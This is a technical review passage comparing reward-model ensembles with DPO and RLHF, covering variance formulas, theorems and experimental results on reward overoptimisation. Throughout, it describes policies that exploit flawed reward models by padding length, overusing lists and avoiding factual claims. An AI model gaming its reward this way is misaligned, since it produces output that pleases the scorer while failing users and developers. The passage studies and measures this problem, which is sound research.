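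No method was best in every setting. The size of the base model and its previous training mattered more than the choice of method. The 20 heads and the single linear head did much better when they started from a model already trained to predict rewards. When they started from a general language model, they did worse than the adapters and the DPO method, which can adjust the rest of the network. The single linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it scored lower than the 20 heads on one of the three datasets. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

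Calibration varied less. For two representative models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the average gap between predicted and actual preference rates was below 0.10 for every method. Zhai and colleagues report gaps of nearly 0.5, but they rescaled their models' scores before measuring the gaps, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

It therefore makes sense for a developer with little compute to start with a good published reward model and add lightweight heads to it before training several complete ensemble members. *RewardUQ* supports that choice only for predicting preferences on a fixed benchmark, not for scoring new responses from a policy in training.

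## What theory predicts about ensembles and about DPO

The benefit of averaging several reward models depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose each of $k$ members misjudges responses by a random amount with variance $v$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $c$. The variance of the summed errors has $k$ terms of size $v$ and $k(k-1)$ terms of size $cv$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the error variance of the mean score:

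$$v\Big(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\Big).$$

If the errors are independent ($c=0$), five members cut the variance to $0.2v$. If $c=0.6$, they cut it only to $0.68v$, and adding more members can't get it below $0.6v$. At that correlation, the second member removes $0.2v$ and the fifth only $0.02v$, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that a fifth member usually added little.

Each member's error then has a part that all members share, with variance $cv$, and a private part, with variance $(1-c)v$. Averaging shrinks only the private part. Disagreement between members also reflects only the private part, so with $c=0.6$ the variance among their scores is $0.4v$ on average. A rule that penalises disagreement therefore does not account for the shared 60% of the error variance.

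### Errors on the selected response

The formula describes errors on a typical response, but best-of-n and PPO favour responses with high scores, and some scores are high because of errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore argues that a guarantee against reward hacking must concern the response the ensemble selects. Its guarantee is an upper bound that grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ candidates. If the ensemble mean's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the largest of $n$ errors averages at most $s\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is $2.9s$ for 64 candidates and $3.7s$ for 1,000.

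More search can therefore cancel the benefit of an ensemble. A five-member ensemble with $c=0.6$ has an error standard deviation 18% below that of a single model. The bound is the same for this ensemble choosing among about 450 responses as for a single model choosing among 64. The true loss may be smaller than the bound, because the response with the largest error is not always the one with the highest score.

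### The cost of an error in the reward

PPO changes the probabilities of all responses instead of picking one from a list. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated what a flawed reward costs if training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\tilde r$ the learned one and $\Delta = \tilde r - r^*$ the error. The optimal policy for $\tilde r$ is the optimal policy for $r^*$ with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Their formula for the loss in true reward simplifies to

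$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\tilde r}}[r^*] = -\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{r^*}}\!\big(r^*,\, \exp(\Delta/\beta)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}\!\big[\exp(\Delta/\beta)\big]}.$$

The loss is positive when the reward model tends to overrate the worse responses. An error that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt causes no loss.

Because the error is inside an exponential and divided by $\beta$, a weaker KL penalty can make a rare flaw common. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining response is defective, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 3. The optimal policy produces the defective response 0.7% of the time at $\beta=1$, 5% at $\beta=0.5$, and 75% at $\beta=0.25$.

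Now suppose the reward is the mean of five models and only one has the flaw. The defective response scores 0.6, less than an ordinary response, and at $\beta=0.25$ its share falls to 0.02%. If all five models have the flaw, the defective response's share is still 75%.

### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved a theorem about ensembles that average their members' scores. It assumes each member is drawn independently from a distribution of possible reward models, such as those that different training seeds would produce. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward over that distribution. As the number of members $k$ grows, the expected true reward of the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score approaches that of the policy trained on $\bar r$. The gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the bound on the gap takes four times as many members.

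The proof has two steps. Independent deviations from $\bar r$ partly cancel, so the root-mean-square distance between the ensemble's mean and $\bar r$ falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$. A second result then converts a distance between two rewards, $r$ and $s$, into a limit on the difference between their policies:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r^*]\big| \le C\,\mathrm{SD}(r^*)\,\mathrm{RMS}(r-s), \qquad C \le \frac{\exp(2B/\beta)}{\beta}.$$

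The standard deviation and the distance are measured on responses from the reference model, and $B$ is the largest absolute value either reward can take.

Converging to $\bar r$ gives the right policy only if the members' average error is zero, apart from a constant for each prompt. Otherwise, a larger ensemble gets closer to the optimal policy for a biased reward. This agrees with the variance formula, where the shared part of the error, with variance $cv$, is the bias that remains however many members there are.

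The theorem assumes bounded rewards, which a developer can ensure by clipping the scores. But the limit on the constant $C$ grows exponentially with the bound $B$. With $B=1$, that limit is 7.4 at $\beta=1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$. The theorem therefore shows how fast the gap shrinks, but not how many members an ensemble needs for good results.

Bounding the rewards also does not make them accurate, and Bradley–Terry training can leave large errors uncorrected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset that compares helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding ten points to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting ten from the score of every refusal would not change the training loss, but a policy trained on those scores would almost never refuse, even when it should.

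The assumption of independent draws fits members that differ only in their random seed. $\bar r$ is then the average for one base model and one dataset, and it includes any errors that come from either. Drawing a new base model for each member would average out some of those errors too. The theorem does not cover adapters trained jointly to be different, like those of Zhai and colleagues, because they are not independent. It also does not cover taking the minimum or median of the members' rewards, or penalizing disagreement.

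The third assumption, exact optimisation, does not hold in practice. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the optimum in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' own experiments. This is not always harmful, because a policy whose training stops early may never exploit the reward model's worst errors.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

DPO has no separate reward model to average, so the main theoretical question is whether leaving that model out changes the final policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the policy can be any distribution over responses, but the particular network a developer trains can represent only some of those distributions.

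Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that RLHF and DPO with restricted networks have the same solutions under certain conditions, however few preference pairs there are. The reward model must be able to express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log-probabilities, and optimisation must be exact. With a reference model, the best-fitting policy overall must also be one that the network can express.

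The best-fitting reward is already the log-ratio of some policy in the class, so reinforcement learning on that reward recovers the same policy that DPO would have found directly. Sampling new responses adds no information about people's preferences, because the reward model that labels them learned those preferences only from the original pairs.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states a stricter condition. It holds that the two objectives are equivalent only if, for every pair,

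$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\,\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

This is the condition for the optimal RLHF policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. It fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. However, equivalence does not seem to depend on it. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data and an unrestricted policy, DPO's loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by exactly $(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l))/\beta$. They differ by the same amount in the RLHF optimum, and both hold whichever response the reference model favours. The condition matters more because it shows that the best policy under either method may still prefer the rejected response.

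### Limited coverage of the possible responses

DPO learns only from responses in its dataset, and its loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, of which the reference model produces only $y_1$ and $y_2$. If DPO learns implicit rewards for these two that are both slightly too low, by 0.01, then with $\beta=0.1$ each response's probability is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of what it should be. The missing 10% or so goes to $y_3$, which never appeared in the data. The DPO loss does not change, because both log-ratios fell by the same amount, but the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite.

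Song and colleagues therefore proved that DPO needs global coverage for a guarantee, meaning that no policy may make any response more than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as likely as the reference model does. Under this condition, if DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, DPO's policy falls short of the optimum by at most order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

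For open-ended text, $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is too large for the guarantee to have practical value. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in the paper's summarisation experiment. The least likely of these has a probability of at most $10^{-249}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{249}$.

RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the same ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the learned scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, a policy can gain at most $2R$ in score over the reference model, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from it is at most $2R/\beta$. RLHF's guarantee has the same form as DPO's, but with a local constant that is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

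This favours RLHF, but it compares guarantees, not the quality of actual policies. The local constant can also be very large. With $R=2$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit on the KL divergence is 80, and Huang and colleagues' policies already ran words together at divergences of about 50 to 85.

The result also assumes that RLHF's rewards are bounded, because developers routinely clip or normalise them, while DPO's log-ratios are not. Song and colleagues note that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score. Their theorem therefore does not contradict that of Swamy and colleagues, who let both methods express the same rewards.

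To test this explanation, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on new, unlabelled samples from the policy. In summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered the KL divergence from 45 to 27 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4%. The win rate was still below PPO's, so poor control of KL divergence probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage on this task.

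### Models that cannot express the truth

The equivalence can also fail with perfect coverage and unlimited data, if one of the models is too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which method should do better in each case. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and exact optimisation, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

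| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO do equally well |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | RLHF and DPO do equally well; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either can do better |

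When the policy is limited but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can express. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, which may be a different policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO's fit as a compromise weighted by how often each comparison occurs in the data. A common comparison between two mediocre responses can therefore affect the fit more than a rare one involving an excellent response. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO cannot always close the gap with RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

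When only the reward model is limited, RLHF loses information that DPO keeps. A developer with little compute could have to limit either the policy or the reward model. A small policy, or one with many frozen layers, favours RLHF, while a small reward model favours DPO.

Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the more limited of two models of the same size, because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished text. A policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which for a partial response $y_{\le t}$ is

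$$q^*(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations from }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)\big].$$

For example, if readers like stories with a good ending, the reward model has to recognise a good ending, but the policy has to choose opening sentences that are likely to lead to one.

They tested the predictions by training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with RLHF and online DPO on prompts from a safety dataset. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when only the final block and scoring layer of the reward model were trained. Both results match the theory, but in the first case RLHF used the gold reward model, which no developer would have. Another limitation is that the experiment measured harmlessness rather than the quality of open-ended writing.

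### Limited preference data

Shi and colleagues also compared the methods when both models can express the truth but the data are limited. They built a task in which the policy writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only $m$ of its $d$ features. An estimator that uses at most $m$ features can learn this reward from $N$ preference pairs with a squared error of order $m\log d/N$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/N$ once $N$ is above roughly $d^2$, because the policy must also account for what may follow the first token, which depends on many more features. With $d=1{,}000$ and $m=10$, $d/N$ is about 14 times as large as $m\log d/N$.

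This advantage depends on an estimator that may have to search through combinations of features, which is impractical with many features. For a faster estimator, the theorem guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{m\log d/N}$. When $N$ is above $d^2$, this bound is larger than $d/N$, so the theorem does not prove that the faster estimator beats DPO. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. However, in a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a standard reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

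Swamy and colleagues propose a more general explanation. Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple functions, and judging a text may be simpler than writing one. RLHF would then first find a simple reward that fits the preferences and then consider only policies that are optimal for that reward, while DPO searches among all policies. They proved that RLHF restricts the search this way if the network can express the optimal policy for the learned reward, but they did not prove that the true reward is simple. They expect RLHF's advantage to disappear with unlimited data.

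Their experiments on summaries support this explanation. Training on new samples ranked by a reward model gave win rates 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same preference pairs. The advantage shrank to about one point for two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge. It vanished when the preferences were based on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. To predict that score, a reward model would need to have learned the reference summary, and a policy that had learned it could simply generate it.

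None of these theorems compares an ensemble with DPO. With unlimited data and exact fitting, as in Shi and colleagues' table, all members of an ensemble would normally learn the same reward, so averaging them would change nothing. An ensemble can reduce only the random errors from limited data and from training, so it should help RLHF most when preference data are scarce. That is also when Shi and colleagues expect a single reward model to have an advantage over DPO.

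## Experiments that test ensembles against a single reward model

In theory, an ensemble removes only the errors its members do not share. Testing how much this helps requires letting a policy exploit the reward models and measuring the damage. Most of the evidence comes from two 2023 papers, which disagree. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles could practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it but left several obvious flaws in the text.

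### A reward model in place of human raters

Coste and colleagues took their design from the simulation by Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model replaces human raters. The proxy reward models in that simulation had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion. Because the design needs no human raters, it can test very heavy optimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to choices among up to 1,000 responses and checked its predictions for up to 60,000.

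They also distinguish two kinds of error in a reward model, which matters for what an ensemble can do. One is noise. Suppose a proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. A response with a proxy score of $s$ then has an expected gold score of

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

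If the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variance, a proxy score of 2 means an expected gold score of 1. Averaging five proxies with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, so an average score of 2 means an expected gold score of 1.67. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective, but it can't make the expected gold score fall as the proxy score rises.

In the experiments, the gold score did fall. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a second kind of error, which appears when the policy writes text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps doing so even when extra words no longer improve the text. An ensemble corrects this only if its members extrapolate differently.

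### Results with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The prompts were general instructions from the public AlpacaFarm dataset. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of such pairs, so the team also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The proxies ranked between 60% and 75% of unseen pairs correctly.

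In best-of-n, the 44-million-parameter proxies chose among up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 A100 GPU-hours. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation.

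Percentages like these are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The same paper gives win rates judged by the gold model, which look more modest. With noisy labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies won on about 58% of prompts against a single proxy. Ensembles of the largest proxies won on 72% with the mean and 74% with the variance penalty.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the team needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the final gold score fell. This is probably because a KL penalty limits every change to the policy, including the good ones, while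 a variance penalty mostly limits changes that the ensemble members score differently.

The variance among the members' scores fits that explanation. During PPO with noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the members' mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Win rates against a single proxy were 59% to 63% with the variance penalty, depending on the proxies' size. With the mean, the win rate was 51% for the smallest proxies, which is no real advantage, and 56% for the largest.

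A developer who trains five reward models and wants to keep only the best probably can't choose it by validation loss, the usual measure. In one best-of-n comparison, the proxy reward model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

The paper also includes some of the answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy with a single reward model named the right one, then repeated sentence after sentence that it is a major hub. The ensemble policies rambled less, but the one with the variance penalty placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, and its analogy for cloud computing kept returning to quick and easy access to data. So a better gold score did not always mean a good answer, at least from a policy this small. An ensemble can stop the policy from optimizing a faulty reward, but it can't supply facts the policy doesn't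 know.

### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and of an assistant's replies in dialogue. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue. From their 25 reward models per task and size, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with different pre-training seeds and one with only different fine-tuning seeds.

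The main judge was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. For each prompt, it compared the selected response with one from the supervised model. These are the best-of-n win rates, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue, when the ensembles average their members' scores:

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pre-training seeds |
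|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model in every row. Fine-tuning seeds added 1.4 to 2.6 points and pre-training seeds 2.5 to 5.8.

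The table also compares five small reward models with one larger one. Five models of 770 million parameters have 3.9 billion in total, more than a single 3-billion-parameter model. With different fine-tuning seeds, the five smaller models never matched the single model of the next size up. With different pre-training seeds, they beat it once, on dialogue, and nearly equalled it on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%). Coste and colleagues recommend ensembles partly because a larger reward model needs more pre-training. But a developer who can download a larger pre-trained model avoids that work, and on these figures the larger model is usually the better one to try first.

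With PPO, the differences depended on how far the policy could move. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.3, which holds the policy close to its starting point, single models and ensembles scored almost the same on summaries. At weaker penalties they separated. The next table gives T5-XXL's average score for the summaries at a coefficient of 0.03 and then at 0.01, again with the mean as the combining rule:

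| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

A fall from the first number to the second is a sign of overoptimisation, because the policy had more freedom to raise its reward but produced worse summaries. With the smallest reward models, the score fell for the single model and for both kinds of ensemble. At the middle size, only the ensemble with different pre-training seeds avoided a fall. At the largest size, no score fell, but the ensembles still scored well above the single model.

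T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2 Large, which had not been trained on those comparisons, to choose between responses. They collected eight judgments for each order of presentation and took the majority. In best-of-n with the largest reward models, ensembles still beat single models on both tasks. Varying the pre-training seed still helped on summaries, but on dialogue the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. For PPO, the PaLM 2 Large judgments showed more overoptimisation than T5-XXL had, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the supervised model.

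### Flaws that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the generated text. They used PPO to train policies against ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds, and against each member separately. These were their most diverse ensembles, and each reward model had 770 million parameters.

In dialogue, the policies trained against three of the five members, and the one trained against the ensemble, gave about half of their answers as lists. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had a list format, and the figure was about the same for preferred and rejected responses. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries and of the longest passage copied from the original post. Preferred summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, so PPO had greatly amplified a slight preference for length.

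In a third task, the reward models scored factual accuracy, meaning whether a news article supported its summary. The policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which make fewer claims and so have fewer chances to be wrong. All the ensemble members rewarded such summaries, and ensembles brought only small gains on this task, whichever kind of seed varied.

The members fail together because their scores are a poor measure of uncertainty far from the training data. Suppose five members add 0.09, 0.095, 0.1, 0.105 and 0.11 points for every extra word. A summary 50 words longer than usual then gains between 4.5 and 5.5 points. Even the lowest score rises by 4.5 points, so a policy trained on the minimum will also write longer summaries. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 would begin to discourage length only after 2,000 extra words.

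### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers found that ensembles usually beat a single reward model. They differ on whether overoptimisation remains, and the source of the labels probably explains much of this difference.

In a simulation, the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the resulting policy. If it scores long answers higher, then a proxy that rewards length is correct by definition, and a policy that writes longer answers counts as improved. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design, because it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, which is another reason the results might not transfer outside the simulation. Flipping 25% of the labels adds noise, but it does not reproduce a bias that many labellers share, such as a preference for confident or well-formatted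 answers.

The judges differ for the same reason. Coste and colleagues used the gold model as the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges: T5-XXL, which had learned from the same labels as the reward models, and another model that had not. The second judge's scores showed more overoptimisation. Had they used T5-XXL alone, their results for the largest reward models would have looked much closer to Coste and colleagues'.

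The studies also differ in how long they trained the policies. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and KL divergence throughout each run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through a run may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at that distance from the reference model. They therefore trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gives it more time to exploit a flaw that all the ensemble members share. This may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. When Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 steps to 10,000, with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the policies trained against their ensembles stayed close to their best gold score.

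Eisenstein and colleagues' more cautious result is the better guide for developers who work with human preference data, as they did. But neither team asked people to rate the finished text. Some readers may like answers in lists, and ratings from model judges can't show how much other readers would mind them.

### Newer tests with ensembles as a baseline

Researchers who propose other remedies for overoptimisation often cite the extra computation that ensembles require. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), for example, calls it prohibitive for online RLHF with large language models. One way to avoid using an ensemble is to run a single reward model several times with dropout, which randomly switches off a few units on each pass, and average the scores.

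*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that averages a reward model's scores over four dropout passes, tested on four published reward models. The team measured how often a model scored a good response clearly above a bad one, and how often it gave two equally good responses nearly the same score. Averaging did not improve the mean of these two rates for any model. The mean barely changed for three models and fell from 69.2% to 63.3% for the fourth. The passes share all their trained weights, so this result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained models. The team also did not train a policy on the averaged scores.

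Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did train policies against a real ensemble. It had three members with different seeds, and the reward was their mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The preferences were simulated. For the two smaller policies the gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and for the two larger ones it was GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The single-model baseline used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Win rates are against the reference responses in each dataset:

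| Task and policy | Before RLHF | Single reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

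On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model with every policy, and it left the smallest policy worse than before RLHF. On AlpacaFarm, the ensemble did better than the single model, as it had for Coste and colleagues. But training with the single model made the AlpacaFarm policy worse, and training with the ensemble only left it about as good as before. Most of the ensemble's figures come from one training run, but those in the first two rows are averages of three.

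The ensemble members were smaller than the single reward model. For the 1-billion-parameter policy, for instance, each had 410 million parameters. Their size does not explain the worst result, because an ensemble of three full-size members did no better, with a win rate of 5.9%. The choice of judge does not explain it either. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model unrelated to the others in the experiment, also favored the single-model policy, preferring its summaries to the reference 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the ensemble policy.

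Having only three members may be part of the problem, though Ono and colleagues did not test larger ensembles. Coste and colleagues saw a clear improvement from adding a fourth. A penalty for disagreement needs a decent estimate of how much the members disagree, and small ensembles give a poor one. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. For three members, the same calculation gives 100%. A penalty that noisy will often fall on the wrong responses.

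Their own method uses one reward model. For each response, it calculates how much that model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of the response's advantage. Training then gives little weight to responses whose sign flips easily, and reverses the update for those whose sign flips most easily. With Pythia 1B, the method reached a win rate of 60.0% on summaries, and each training step took about as long as the baseline's. Developers therefore have protections other than an ensemble, which was far from the best method in this experiment.

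None of these ensemble tests used a policy larger than 3 billion parameters, but policy size may matter less than one might expect. When Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. However, they compared only those two sizes and used no ensembles.

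### An ensemble and DPO on the same task

Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues trained any DPO models, so their results cannot show whether ensemble RLHF or DPO performs better. Ono and colleagues report results for both on one task, summarization with Pythia 1B. DPO's final win rate was 49.2%, compared with 21.0% for RLHF with a single reward model and 6.1% for RLHF with an ensemble.

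Much of that gap comes from overoptimisation late in training. The single-model policy reached 55.8% before its quality collapsed, slightly above DPO's best of 52.3%, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would have done about as well with either method. When training ran past the best point, DPO lost about 3 points, while RLHF with a single reward model lost about 35. The comparison is weak evidence against ensembles in general, because it covers one small policy, short summaries and simulated preferences, and its ensemble did unusually badly.

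## Overoptimisation in DPO, and ensembles used to prevent it

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can still overoptimise, so a developer who uses it may need an ensemble. DPO fits an implicit reward, the policy's log-ratio, to a limited set of preference pairs, and that reward can be wrong about any response outside the set. In Ono and colleagues' experiment, DPO lost only about 3 points when training ran past its best result, but larger experiments show that its quality also rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model.

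### Win rate and KL divergence under DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested for overoptimisation on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size with DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the policy drifts from the reference model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell.

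When $\beta$ was small, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, and then their win rate fell while their KL divergence kept growing. At the same $\beta$, the smallest model reached a much higher KL divergence than the others and got worse almost immediately. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related loss, aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. It generally kept the KL divergence lower, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation.

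The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d(a - b\log d)$, also fits these win rates well. This is only weak evidence that DPO fails in the same way as reinforcement learning, because a quadratic in $d$, which they found for best-of-n, fits about equally well.

A developer can't find the peak from the usual training statistics, because in the same experiments the DPO loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the win rate. So the developer has to generate text from several checkpoints and have it judged, which uses some of the compute that DPO saves. Penalising length during training did not prevent the decline. The study found similar declines on dialogue data and with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, so the problem is not limited to Pythia or to summaries.

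### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two log-ratios, so it can improve while both responses become less likely. Some decline is normal because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those responses resemble its own output. The policy's average log-ratio on that output is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. A policy that moves away from the reference model therefore tends to make the chosen responses less likely on average. In the Pythia experiments, win rates at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and dropped only after the decline passed a certain point.

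It matters which responses gain the lost probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for a very simple model that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose such a model has a vocabulary of seven words, all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "the soup was good and warm" and the rejected one is "the soup was bad and warm". They differ in one word, so DPO only raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad".

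Early in training, the chosen sentence becomes slightly more likely. Once the score of "good" has risen by 2 and that of "bad" has fallen by 2, "good" has a probability of 59%, and each of the five shared words has dropped from 14% to 8%. The rejected sentence is now about 240 times less likely than at the start. But the chosen sentence is also less than a quarter as likely as it was, because five of its words have become less likely. The probability of "good" repeated six times, which neither response contained, has risen from 1 in 118,000 to 4%.

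A real language model uses context, so it can learn to prefer "good" only where it fits. Fisch and colleagues also proved a result that does not assume the model ignores context. It assumes instead that the policy can set the probability of every response freely and that no response appears in more than one pair. Under these assumptions, the DPO loss approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, provided those of the chosen responses stay above zero. A policy can meet this condition while giving nearly all its probability to responses outside the comparison data. Changing $\beta$ does not change this limit, though it affects how quickly training approaches it.

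Stopping training early limits the damage, but imperfectly, because in the simple model pairs of similar responses degrade sooner than pairs of very different ones. Stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs may leave the policy undertrained on the others.

### How well DPO's implicit reward judges unfamiliar text

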